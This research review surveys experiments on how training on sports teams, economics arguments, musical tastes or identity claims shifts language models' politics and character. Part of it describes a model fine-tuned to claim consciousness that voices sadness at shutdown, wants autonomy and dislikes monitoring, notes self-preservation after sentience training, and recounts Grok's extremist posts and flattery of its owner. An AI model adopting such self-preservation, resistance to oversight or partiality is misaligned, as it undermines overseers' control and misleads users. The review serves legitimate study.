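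For this model and these data, any effect of which teams the model learned to name was small compared with the effect of being trained to name teams at all. Unless chance hid it, this rules out the large partisan split that Terry predicted. A modest stereotype effect could still exist, as could a larger one for a group with a more distinctive image.

Graham and colleagues cite Terry for showing that training on sports preferences "shifts political beliefs on unrelated topics". This is accurate, but their paper is about models that infer an ideological identity from their training data. A reader could easily take the sports experiment for another example of that, even though the shift Terry found was not in a stereotyped direction.

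### Other tests of a bare preference

Few experiments train a model only to prefer a brand, country, party or team and then measure its unrelated traits. The closest experiments either train only a preference or measure a broad enough range of traits, but not both.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes three models that learned to favour a country by choosing American options, such as IBM as a supplier for a business. One model was taught the values behind its rules, and it justified its choices by the benefits to America. A second cited the rules. The third learned bare rules with no motive and mostly gave other reasons, though further reinforcement learning led it to mention the benefits to America when it chose American options. These results show how the models explained their preference, but not whether their temper or politics changed. They suggest that a model can favour a country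 without presenting itself as a patriot, and that it may need to be taught the motive as well as the preference before it presents itself as one. Terry's examples are closest to the bare rules, because they give no reason for liking a team.

For brands, there is better evidence about the reverse direction, from general preferences to brand preferences. In Parikh's study, the general preference training that changed models' brand recommendations also led them to choose pesto over ketchup when asked to pick a sauce. Brand preferences are evidently connected to wider tastes, but training on the brands might not change those tastes, because side effects of fine-tuning are often much stronger in one direction than in the other.

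A public dataset called *brand aft* contains examples that could be used to test this. In each one, the model says in one line that it likes a brand such as Ralph Lauren or Whirlpool, and the label "amer_pref" suggests that the examples are meant to teach a preference for American brands. The questions are worded in many ways, which avoids one weakness of Terry's data, but the dataset's page gives no results. A matched-pair test would also need a second set of examples that praise, say, French or Japanese brands in the same words, and a neutral set that praises brands from many countries. An experimenter could then check whether the model trained on American brands had become more patriotic or had only learned to praise brands.

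## Whether a group's tastes and arguments bring the rest of its outlook

A person's favourite team or brand is weak evidence of their wider outlook. A hundred opinions about music or two hundred arguments about tax are much stronger evidence, and models trained on such material shift towards the politics it suggests. It is harder to tell what causes the shift, because the training answers usually combine arguments, tastes and a way of speaking.

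### From one political topic to the others

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on six topics, including immigration, race and science. GPT-4 answered each question once from the left and once from the right, without naming either side. The researchers removed any training question that also touched on another topic, then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on 1,000 answers that covered one topic and leaned one way. GPT-4 then classified the trained models' answers on all six topics as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning.

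Before training, 57 percent of GPT-3.5's answers about science leaned left and 5 percent leaned right. After training on right-leaning answers about race, 6 percent leaned left and 41 percent leaned right. Its answers about the economy shifted further, from 9 to 89 percent right-leaning. Llama-2-7B moved less. After training on right-leaning answers about immigration, it still gave more left-leaning answers about the economy (51 percent) than right-leaning ones (33 percent). Just 100 answers about gender were enough to clearly shift Llama-2-7B's views on the economy and race, although 100 right-leaning ones hardly changed its views on immigration.

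These figures probably overstate how partisan the models became, because the test prompt told them to give an answer that "reflects a distinct political ideology". The prompt listed "neutral" as an option, but the experiment still mostly measured which side a model takes when told to take one. The models also shifted on the 62 questions of the Political Compass, a popular online test. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), right-leaning training moved GPT-3.5 by 0.63 to 0.89, depending on the topic, and Llama-2-7B by only 0.03 to 0.34.

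All the training answers were political, so the experiment shows only that a model's political opinions are linked. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and Wu, 2025) reports that some neurons seem to influence a model's stance on many topics at once. The model's opinions are also more consistent than most people's. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 20 percent of voters held ideologically consistent views. A model that becomes right-leaning on every topic after training on answers about race is therefore probably closer to the popular image of a conservative than to most people who vote conservative.

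### Economics, country music and hip-hop

Graham and colleagues looked for the same effect in data that few people would call propaganda, since its economics answers are dry and academic. One question is what determines the best tax base. The right-leaning answer is a case for taxing consumption, on the grounds that taxes on capital discourage investment. The left-leaning answer is a case for taxing capital and wealth, and the reason given is that the rich hold most of both. The balanced answer is about the trade-off between efficiency and fairness.

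The music answers are chattier. When a parent wants music for the children, the right-coded answer recommends Johnny Cash, Willie Nelson, the Beatles and a little Bach, and praises "lyrics that aren't filthy". The left-coded answer suggests Stevie Wonder, the Beatles, Janelle Monáe and some of the cleaner Kendrick Lamar. Another pair of datasets contains answers to 150 questions about musical taste, written in one dataset as a classical-music snob and in the other as someone open to all music.

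The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on each dataset. A second copy of GPT-4.1 then acted as judge and gave every answer a lean score from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The measure of change is

shift = average score of the trained model − average score of the untrained model

so a negative shift is a move to the right. The test questions covered ten ideological topics outside the training data, such as criminal justice and health, and eight everyday areas, such as food and leisure.

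On the ideological topics, the right-leaning economics model shifted by −0.19 on average and the left-leaning one by +0.17. The table below averages the paper's results by topic. Its results come from a separate round of scoring, so its economics figures differ slightly from the two above.

| Training answers | Right-coded | Left-coded | Balanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economics, academic tone | −0.20 | +0.19 | −0.05 |
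| Economics, assistant tone | −0.13 | +0.16 | −0.02 |
| Business and finance advice | −0.13 | +0.15 | −0.01 |
| Country fan / hip-hop and indie fan | −0.22 | +0.15 | |
| Classical snob / open to all music | −0.03 | +0.16 | |

In the matched-pair test, with the balanced model as the control, the academic economics models have a group part of about 0.20 and a shared part of about 0.05. Terry found almost the reverse for team names, with a shared change and no clear partisan difference. Training on business and finance advice used only 62 questions, on matters such as pricing and portfolios, and had about three-quarters of the effect. Another model, trained on 50 answers that treated individual workplace complaints as signs of systemic problems, moved left by 0.15.

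The country model also moved right in everyday areas, for example by 0.18 on questions about daily life. The hip-hop model changed much less there, and in five of the eight areas its shift was too small to distinguish from zero.

A judge might mistake the tone of an answer for politics, so Graham and colleagues also ran two tests without a judge. In the first, the models answered 159 questions by choosing between a left-coded and a right-coded option. The right-leaning economics model chose the left-coded option 23 percent of the time, the balanced model 60 percent and the left-leaning model 84 percent.

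The second test compared the models' answers to 1,506 Pew Research Center survey questions with those of real Democrats and Republicans. Untrained GPT-4.1 was slightly closer to Democrats, by 0.047 on a scale where 1 means identical answers. Training on right-leaning economics reduced this gap to 0.008, and training on left-leaning economics widened it to 0.072. The country model was closer to Republicans, by 0.058. On one set of questions about guns, the country model was closer to Republicans by 0.23 and the hip-hop model was closer to Democrats by the same amount. Terry had predicted this kind of difference for Southern and coastal teams.

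Graham and colleagues seem to have trained GPT-4.1 only once on each dataset, so their margins of error account for the choice of test questions but not for chance differences between training runs. This could matter because Ye and colleagues report that some datasets produce surprising side effects in one training run but not in a second. The economics result is unlikely to be a fluke, since three versions of the data gave similar results, but the country and hip-hop results each come from a single GPT-4.1 model.

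The effects were much smaller in a replication on Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google. The economics models shifted by −0.04 and +0.09, and the country and hip-hop models by −0.04 and +0.02. Gemma's country model didn't take on a consistent outlook either. It moved right on cultural taste (−0.17) and education (−0.15) but left on criminal justice (+0.07) and non-Western politics (+0.10). The difference was clearer in the forced choices, where the country model chose the left-coded option 12 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for untrained Gemma and 54 percent for the hip-hop model.

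### Extreme answers

Some of the trained models gave answers far more extreme than anything in their training data. The right-leaning economics model generated an answer suggesting that racial disparities mostly reflect differences in skills and preferences. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning one generated an argument that redistribution usually requires at least the threat of violence.

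The researchers measured this with 85 prompts designed to draw out far-right views and 85 designed to draw out far-left ones, and scored the answers from 0 (not extreme) to 1. They also asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", 20 times each, and counted the extreme answers.

| Model | Far-right prompts | Far-left prompts | Extreme answers to open questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
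| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Country fan | 0.65 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Hip-hop and indie fan | 0.28 | 0.40 | 6% |

For economics, the scores on the far-right prompts have little to do with ideology. The balanced model scored as high as the right-leaning one, and the right-leaning one scored slightly higher on the far-left prompts than on the far-right ones. Many of these prompts push the model towards an extreme answer, and training seems to have made the economics models more likely to give one.

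On the open questions, which don't favour any answer, the models differ as you would expect from their training. The estimates are rough because there are only eight questions (the 95 percent interval for the country model runs from 23 to 80 percent). Even so, the country model's answers included antisemitic claims about political power. It's hard to believe that half of what a typical country fan says about other groups is extreme, so if the model did take on a character, it was a caricature.

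The Pew results also fit this. The country model's closeness to Democrats fell from 0.709 to 0.619, while its closeness to Republicans rose only from 0.662 to 0.677. That rise should have been much larger if the model had adopted the views of real Republicans. It mostly became less like Democrats, much as GPT-4o did when it was told in its prompt that it was a Republican. The right-leaning economics model became more like Republicans (0.703) and stayed as close to Democrats as before, so its shift looks more like a move towards a real group average.

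### How well a stereotype explains the shifts

Graham and colleagues conclude that the model infers a "latent ideological identity" from its training data and applies it elsewhere. The best evidence is that training on opposite answers to the same questions moved the models in opposite directions on topics the data never mentioned. Ordinary damage from fine-tuning wouldn't do that, and nearly all the models did as well on a maths test as before. The answers about country music also had political effects.

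However, the country answers are in the voice of a conservative fan, and some of their content is conservative too. Disapproval of filthy lyrics, for instance, is a moral view as well as a musical one. The model may have extended a little conservatism to other topics, as GPT-3.5 did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, without linking country music to politics.

The balanced economics model started left of centre, so it may have moved right simply by learning to be balanced. On new economics questions, it scored 0.50, exactly the centre of the scale, compared with 0.54 for the untrained model. In Gemma, balanced training also moved the average score on other topics towards the centre, from 0.58 to 0.52. The economics model's move to the right is therefore less of a problem for the stereotype explanation than it first seems, and it need not reflect the right-wing associations that Graham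 and colleagues see in balanced economics.

The classical-music model moved right on personal relationships (−0.19) but left on non-Western politics (+0.10) and the environment (+0.08). Graham and colleagues explain that a snobbish music professor isn't clearly right-wing. The mixed result fits the inferred-character view better than a direct link between classical music and the right, which would shift the model in one direction on every topic. But they gave this explanation after the fact, and nobody recorded beforehand what such a professor would think about the environment.

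The training also affected choices between literal directions. The researchers gave the models 160 choices, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. Untrained GPT-4.1 chose right 44.5 percent of the time, the right-trained academic model 49 percent and the left-trained one 36 percent. Right-trained models also came to prefer clockwise and starboard, though not east. Conservatives are not stereotyped as preferring clockwise, so this looks like a link between the political and directional meanings of "right".

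Even so, for this to happen, the model must somehow have connected dry answers about tax with the political sense of "right". That suggests it had learned a political label, which is less than a character but more than a set of separate opinions. Word association probably explains little of the other results, because the effect on turning was small, Gemma did not show it, and the economics models differed far more in their political choices than in their choices about turning.

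### The same answers in a prompt

If a model can recognise the kind of person who would give the training answers, a few of those answers in its prompt might be enough to bring out the same outlook. To test this, Graham and colleagues gave five of the answers to a version of GPT-4.1 that had not been trained on them, and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics.

On new economics questions, five example answers had most of the effect of fine-tuning. Right-leaning answers shifted the model by −0.21, compared with −0.26 from fine-tuning, and left-leaning answers shifted it by +0.17, compared with +0.24. On the ten other topics, the left-leaning answers shifted the model by +0.15 on average, compared with +0.21 from fine-tuning. The right-leaning answers shifted it by only −0.01, compared with −0.21, and on criminal justice they moved it slightly left.

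Such a prompt previews the effect of fine-tuning on the left-leaning economics data, but it would have given almost no warning of the effect of the right-leaning data. Prompting GPT-4.1 with examples from the classical-music snob moved it left on most topics, whereas training it on the full dataset moved it slightly right on average. One possible reason is that GPT-4.1 already leans left, and any prompt that invites it to be opinionated brings this out.

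Five example answers were enough for the model to argue like a conservative economist about economics, but not to answer like one about crime. This is some evidence against a simple version of the inferred-character view. The model may need more examples to infer the rest of the character, or it may infer the character immediately while its safety training suppresses some of the character's answers. Graham and colleagues point out that the gap between prompting and training is largest for answers that safety training would normally suppress. When they described the economist in the prompt instead of giving examples, the model's tone changed a great deal, but its politics changed less coherently.

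### What arguments and voice contribute

With the same economic arguments in ChatGPT's standard tone, the difference between the right-leaning and left-leaning models was about a quarter smaller, according to the judge. The difference fell only from 61 to 56 percentage points in the forced choices, and it grew slightly in the Pew questions. For economics, the arguments therefore account for at least three-quarters of the average shift and possibly all of it.

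Voice seems to matter more for extreme answers. On the open questions, the right-leaning economics model gave extreme answers 28 percent of the time after training on the academic version and 2 percent after training on the assistant version. Perhaps training on answers in the usual assistant tone leaves the default persona in place. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studies the related question of how the spread of a learned behaviour depends on the persona that training evokes and how that persona compares with the default one. But the assistant tone had the opposite effect on the classical-music model, raising its rate of extreme answers from 7 to 12 percent.

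In another experiment, Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate food safety advice in the style of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination, while keeping the facts correct. A model trained on this text became more credulous about alternative medicine, by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and even about architecture, by 0.55. The judge may partly have been scoring the wellness tone, since answers about hobbies and games also moved by 0.27. However, the model also became worse at correcting users with dangerous delusions. Its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58, while the score of a model trained on the same advice in plain scientific prose rose to 0.82.

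A researcher on LessWrong tested whether training a model to write in a politician's style also changes its political views. GPT-4o mini rewrote 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. It then rated almost all of the rewrites as politically neutral, and more of the rest as left-wing than right-wing. After training on these rewrites, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the Political Compass test. The effect was smaller but still present when half the data kept Wallace's own wording.

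The essay contains no modern politics, so its style must have made the model authoritarian. But Trump's style is associated with one very famous man, so this experiment is more like the one with 90 facts about Hitler than like training on the voice of a typical voter. It would also help to train a model on the same essay rewritten in another brash style, such as a boxing promoter's. If that model also became authoritarian, the cause would be brashness rather than the association with Trump.

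One commenter asked how this differs from subliminal learning, in which a model passes a trait to another model through data with no visible trace of it. Anthropic found that such transfer doesn't reliably work between different base models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are an exception, probably because they started from the same checkpoint. Anthropic doesn't mention GPT-4o mini, which rewrote the essay, as part of this exception, so the obvious change of style is a more likely explanation than hidden patterns. Training a model from another company on the same text would show which explanation is right.

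The researcher also suggests that AI models may lean left because they associate the polite style of an assistant with left-wing people. If so, moving a model away from that style could be enough to move it right. The balanced economics answers shifted GPT-4.1 by −0.05 when written in academic prose but only −0.02 when written in the assistant's tone, which fits this idea. Another commenter objected that a helpful, knowledgeable assistant would more naturally be apolitical, and blamed companies for training their models to avoid saying anything too right-wing.

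### What taste contributes by itself

Taste is harder to separate from the rest. Training a model on the country answers in the assistant's tone would be the obvious way to do it. Graham and colleagues list this dataset but report no results for it, and none of the 22 trained models they count used it. They do report that in the other pair of music datasets, the assistant's tone cut the difference between the classical snob and the open-minded listener by about half. But in those answers the two listeners argue about taste more than they express it. The open-minded listener's objection that "good taste" usually means "tastes like mine", for example, is close to a political argument about equality.

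Woodruff provides better evidence that taste alone can have wide effects, because training on unpopular tastes caused much more misalignment than training on popular ones. Woodruff had first noticed that models misaligned by training on false medical advice, lies or cheating tended to prefer unpopular art and music. But no familiar group is known for liking out-of-tune recorder solos, so it is hard to see the effect of training on unpopular tastes as a model taking on a group's outlook.

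*Do LLMs Learn Hidden Preferences from Neutral Feedback*, a preliminary Stanford study, tested a much weaker signal. It used pairs of chatbot answers from conversations without political content. People in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico had chosen the answer they preferred in each pair, with about 600 pairs per country. The researchers trained four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one on each country's preferences. They then asked each copy 2,556 international survey questions and compared its answers with public opinion in the four countries.

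None of the copies became reliably closer to opinion in its own country. All four were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion. The main differences were in punctuation. The American model used more colons and the British model more question marks. A classifier using such features to tell the two apart was right 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

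The study's author warns that this null result doesn't prove there is no effect. The model is very small, about a sixty-fourth the size of Terry's, and may never have learned much about what Chileans think. The signal was also faint, because the annotators' nationality could show only in which of two chatbot answers they preferred. A stronger signal can change a model's preferences. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that models came to prefer the UK after training on text that another model had written with warmth towards it, even though the researchers had removed all references to the country.

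We therefore don't know how much of the country model's shift came from its preference for country music. One way to test this would be to train one model to name country singers and another to name hip-hop artists, with no reasons given, as Terry did with teams. If the two models then gave conflicting answers about guns, that would show that training on taste alone can change a model's answers on other subjects.

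## Whether a claimed or assigned identity does more than favouring

A model trained to name country singers might learn only a preference for country music, whereas one trained to say "I'm from Tennessee" also learns which group it belongs to. If the inferred-character view is right, claiming an identity should therefore give a model more of the group's character than favouring the group does. The closest experiments concern AI identity rather than fans or voters, and look at what a model says about being an AI and about which company or country it comes from.

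### Training a model to say it is conscious

In *The Consciousness Cluster*, Chua and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 600 examples in which it claims to be conscious, which it normally denies. The model still called itself an AI, so the training changed only one claim about its identity. The researchers then tested 20 preferences that the examples didn't cover.

The trained model said it was sad about being shut down, wanted more autonomy from its developer and disliked having its reasoning monitored. Some of its other preferences did not change. This counts against the idea that the model had just become more opinionated or more inclined to complain, because that should have changed nearly all of its preferences.

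Three kinds of control help to show what caused the change. Training the model to say it was a toaster tests whether any strange claim would have the same effect. Training it to say it was an AI without consciousness tests whether claiming to be an AI is enough, and training it to say it was a conscious human tests whether claiming consciousness is enough. None of these produced the same set of preferences, so the effect seems to require claiming to be both an AI and conscious. The effect was weaker in open models.

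The science-fiction stereotype of the conscious computer could explain these preferences, and it might also explain the self-preservation that Hunter and colleagues found after training a model to claim sentience. But the preferences could also follow from the claim itself. Anything that has experiences arguably has something to lose by being shut down, and a model could reach that conclusion without having learned the stereotype.

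The two explanations are hard to separate because they predict many of the same preferences. But fictional computers also tend to deceive and harm people, while the trained GPT-4.1 stayed cooperative, which is evidence against its having adopted the crudest version of the stereotype. The conscious-human control can't settle which explanation is right, because questions about shutdown and monitoring hardly apply to a human, even though a human has as much reason as a conscious AI to fear the end of its existence.

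Another possibility is that the fine-tuned model is role-playing. Prompts that told the model to play a conscious AI had a stronger effect than the fine-tuning, so the model must already have had a fuller version of this character than the training brought out. The fine-tuned model might be a mixture of that character and the usual Assistant. Or the prompts might produce a caricature, as asking for predictions of Republicans' answers did with the inkblots.

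For teams and parties, it matters which explanation is right. Being conscious is a reason to object to being shut down, but being a Southerner isn't a reason to support gun rights, even though the two tend to go together. If GPT-4.1 was working out what follows from a belief, the result is only weak evidence about whether claiming to be Southern would make a model conservative, but it is considerably better evidence if GPT-4.1 was drawing on a stereotype.

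### Training a model not to call itself an AI

In an experiment posted on LessWrong, a researcher used reinforcement learning to take away two small models' identity as AIs without giving them a new one. The models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, were trained on about 200 prompts that probed how they identified themselves. GPT-5.4-mini scored each reply. Not referring to itself as an AI earned a model up to 60 percent of the reward, and being engaging and being coherent earned up to 20 percent each.

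When asked what it was, Mistral then described much the same person each time. She was usually an American Catholic and an immigrant or the child of immigrants, often called Maria. Llama described a series of outdoorsy, working-class Americans, including a park ranger called Emily. When the question excluded human identities, Mistral described itself as a house cat and Llama as various wild animals.

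The reward influenced which identity the models claimed, so that identity may not be who the models "are" underneath the Assistant, or even the most typical person in their pretraining text. One commenter pointed out that the training favoured whatever GPT-5.4-mini rated as engaging and coherent, which isn't the same as the next most likely identity. The researcher agreed that the engagement score probably encouraged autobiography, and reported that without it the models settled on flat denials and evasions.

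The result also rests on one training run per model. Reinforcement learning can settle on whichever successful answer it finds first. Mistral's consistency across conversations shows only that this run settled on Maria, and another run might have settled on a different identity.

The researcher also asked the models 35 political and social questions before and after training. After training, both answered more directly and leaned further towards progressive positions on most topics. Llama's new characters were rural workers, whose stereotyped politics would probably not have moved it to the left. A commenter suggested that the models had dropped the Assistant's deliberate neutrality and revealed leanings from earlier training, which is close to Terry's explanation for the sports models. The researcher compared the trained models only with the originals. Comparing them with a model trained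 to state opinions while still calling itself an AI would show whether the human identity made any difference.

### From belonging to liking

Telling a model who it is strongly affects what it favours. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and had them write one of two names next to each word. On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o matched its own name with the pleasant words and a rival's with the unpleasant ones at least 90 percent of the time. This preference disappeared when the researchers used the API, where GPT-4o was not told which model it was.

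One line in the system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation) restored it, and a false line reversed it. The table shows how often GPT-4o's answers favoured the first name over the second.

| Pair | Told it is ChatGPT | Told it is Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT over Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% |
| Sam Altman over Sundar Pichai | 38% | 9% |

The preference extended to the company and, less strongly, to its chief executive. Even when assigned the ChatGPT identity, the model favoured Google's Pichai over OpenAI's Altman, so the identity shifted an existing opinion without replacing it.

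In the most revealing test, the models were told that they were Kingo, an invented model. They favoured both Kingo and its fictitious maker, Ramp AI. No pretraining text describes Kingo's typical supporter, so a stereotype of the group can't explain this. The models seem to have learned a more general pattern from human writing, that people speak well of themselves and their own side.

Lehr and colleagues argue that this is neither priming nor role-play. The line "You are not ChatGPT" contains the same name but did not produce the same preference, which is good evidence against priming. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the effect, but this is weaker evidence against role-play, since a model playing ChatGPT can play it as partisan despite an instruction to be fair. If the default Assistant is itself a character, as Marks and colleagues argue, it isn't clear what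 the alternative to role-play would be.

The effect carried over to practical judgments, but it was small. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated a job applicant who praised GPT at 5.17 on a seven-point scale and one who praised Gemini at 4.98. When told it was Gemini, it slightly preferred the applicant who praised Gemini. But Lehr and colleagues measured only preferences. A model that favours OpenAI after being told it is ChatGPT may share none of the temperament or politics of OpenAI's staff.

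Membership doesn't always lead to favouritism, either. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) describes games in which eight agents, divided into two arbitrarily named groups, share out points. In all 15 OpenAI models tested, agents copied the conduct they had seen. Their favouritism was close to zero when they had watched their group treat everyone equally, and they favoured *outsiders* when their group had done so. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that visible labels showing an agent's model family affect cooperation, and a test with false labels suggests that the label itself is the cause. In both studies, the information about the group in the prompt affects behaviour more than any real membership does.

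### Whether models side with their makers

Released models can often name the company that made them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether this affects how models discuss bad news. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, in 25 kinds of prompt, and had other models score how favourable each answer was.

Under the paper's measure of partiality, a company's models count as partial only if they are kinder to its stories than their general kindness and other models' treatment of the same stories would predict. Scores run from −1 to 1, though a model would have to behave absurdly to score near either end. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear partiality.

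Finke and Casper registered the test in advance, so the pattern is well documented, but its cause is unclear. They suggest that a company could deliberately train its models to protect its reputation, or could do so by accident, for example by including employees' writing in the training data. A model could also develop this aim by itself, because its maker's reputation is useful to it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and none of them requires a model to resemble its maker's staff.

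The results for Google don't fit a simple rule that models favour their makers. Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the three Google models in this study, and when Lehr and colleagues told it that it was Gemini, it favoured Google over OpenAI 85 percent of the time. Perhaps it favours Google only when told it is Gemini, or perhaps word associations don't carry over to discussions of the news.

### Grok and Elon Musk's opinions

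The best-known case of a model looking up its maker's opinion before giving its own is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched his posts on the social network X, and answered "Israel".

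The searches are documented, and other users saw the same thing. In one case, though, Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". The wording of the question also mattered. When Willison asked whom *one* should support, Grok ran several searches and produced a long comparison of both sides. The Decoder reported that Grok didn't look up Musk's views on harmless matters such as the best type of mango.

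Grok's system prompt said that xAI had built it but did not instruct it to look up Musk's views. Willison guessed that the model had reasoned from this and from Musk's ownership of xAI. xAI later gave much the same explanation in a statement that Willison also reproduced. The company said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI then added a line to the prompt instructing Grok to rely on its own analysis.

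This is a fairly explicit case of an affiliation supplying an opinion, but it isn't stereotype transfer. Grok looked up Musk's own views rather than relying on a general picture of what xAI's supporters think, and it couldn't have done this in the same way without a search tool. Even the role of ownership is less certain than the two explanations suggest, because in the reasoning it displayed to Willison, Grok cited Musk's *influence* as the reason for consulting him. Checking whether Grok also looked up other influential people who don't own xAI would have helped to separate the effect of ownership from that of influence.

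Other signs of loyalty to Musk had different causes, or unknown ones. In February 2025, Grok refused to use sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI cofounder said an employee had added an instruction to do this to the system prompt without asking anyone (Fortune, 2025). Later that year, Grok began to claim that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein. Musk blamed manipulative prompts from users, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

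Grok's politics also differ from those of other models. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on 107 propositions from Swedish politics, and Grok's positions correlated least with the rest. It was more favourable to deporting dual citizens and to banning burqas in public, and it opposed a third legal gender, which the other five supported on average. The comparison doesn't show why. Grok might have inferred such views from its connection with Musk. A more direct explanation is that Musk has tried to make Grok challenge what he regards as the industry's "woke" orthodoxy, an effort reported in The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025).

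### The "MechaHitler" posts

On 8 July 2025, the day before the release of Grok 4, the version of Grok that replies to users on X posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed an update containing outdated code. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes the company as saying the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

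Grok's account on X later named three instructions that xAI had singled out in tests, and Willison reproduced them. One told the chatbot that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. On this explanation, Grok mostly imitated the people it was talking to, including extremists.

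An essay on LessWrong offers a different explanation, which is close to the inferred-character view. Its author gave a model a 300-word description of a half-French character from a story, and the model began to talk about wine and cheese in its first reply. When the prompt included the full story, the model played her convincingly. The author concludes that thin descriptions produce stereotypes, and applies this to Grok. Part of the prompt that xAI published described Grok as "maximally based", a term of praise in right-wing internet culture, and contained little else about who Grok was.

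To test the idea, the author gave the base version of Llama 3.1 the published excerpt of Grok's prompt, along with sample dialogues built from replies to a 21 June post in which Musk asked users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on. The author changed the names to "Grak" and "XYZAI" so that the model couldn't draw on text about Grok in its training data. Llama then gave answers like Grok's about Hitler and about the people Grok had attacked.

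This shows that such material is enough to produce the behaviour in a model unconnected to xAI, but not that the same thing happened in Grok. Nobody outside xAI knows whether those replies were in Grok's training data, and the author put them in a prompt as a substitute for fine-tuning. The sample dialogues were also already offensive, so Llama may have continued them in the same tone without filling in anyone's character. Running the test with the prompt excerpt alone, and again with the dialogues alone, would show which of them produced the behaviour.

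In a post quoted by Maginative, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". This puts at least some of the blame on the model's training, which xAI's apology had ruled out as a cause. Outsiders can't check this because xAI has published Grok's prompts but little about its training data, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

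Web search also played a part, at least after the release of Grok 4. According to the xAI statement that Willison reproduced, the new model had no surname, so when people asked for one it searched the internet, found the jokes about MechaHitler and gave that as its name. A reader who saw only the answer could easily have mistaken a name taken from a search result for a lasting change of character.

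### Claude's tastes

The same essay describes a milder case. When asked about its tastes, Anthropic's Claude names books such as *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and *The Remains of the Day*, musicians such as Radiohead and Björk, San Francisco and Kyoto as dream cities, and the Subaru Outback as its preferred car. The answers vary, but the author finds the general impression consistent and describes it as an idealised liberal knowledge worker from Berkeley.

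The author thinks it unlikely that Anthropic trained these tastes deliberately, and suggests that Claude inferred them from the values it was trained on. People who write about "human flourishing", for example, tend to come from a particular milieu with its own tastes in books and beer. If this is right, Claude went from values to tastes, the reverse of what Terry hoped to see with sports teams.

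The answers are easy to check, but the explanation is a conjecture. The essay doesn't report how often each answer appears, and it compares Claude's favourites with others Claude could have named, not with those of other models. Many of the choices are also famous. *The Godfather* and *Casablanca* are on many lists of great films, so a model with no particular character might name them too. Some of this taste may also come from preference training that companies have in common, like the liking for pesto in Parikh's study.

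The autobiography Claude invents fits the Berkeley character less well than Claude's tastes do. In different conversations it has claimed to be Italian-American, to have a Japanese wife, to live in Thailand and to have been a new postdoc. Several of these claims matched the topic of conversation. Claude claimed Italian ancestry when discussing the restaurant chain Olive Garden, and a home in Thailand when giving advice about online sellers there. It seems to have been making itself relatable to the user, which doesn't require a settled character. Its habit of suggesting a certain Berkeley café as a setting is also less striking given that the author was discussing a story set in Berkeley.

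### Favouring a country and resembling its people

Models from different countries differ in their political judgments. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in six languages and then rate how favourable each description was. Chinese models working in Chinese were more favourable to Chinese, Russian and North Korean leaders, while American models working in English were more favourable to Hong Kong's opposition and to Chinese human rights activists. These two groups differ in both maker and language, and each had a separate effect.

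Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, studied when in training such favour appears. They gave small models stories about disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After post-training, six of the seven families had shifted towards their maker's side. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B went from neutral to favouring China by odds of about 18 to 1. With only seven families, the number that shifted could be due to chance, and Qwen was the only Chinese model to end up clearly pro-China.

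Models don't favour their maker's country on every test. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 12 American and 12 Chinese models to help users gain power at someone else's expense, and varied the nationalities involved. Models from both countries were readier to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others, although the researchers had expected each model to side with its maker's country.

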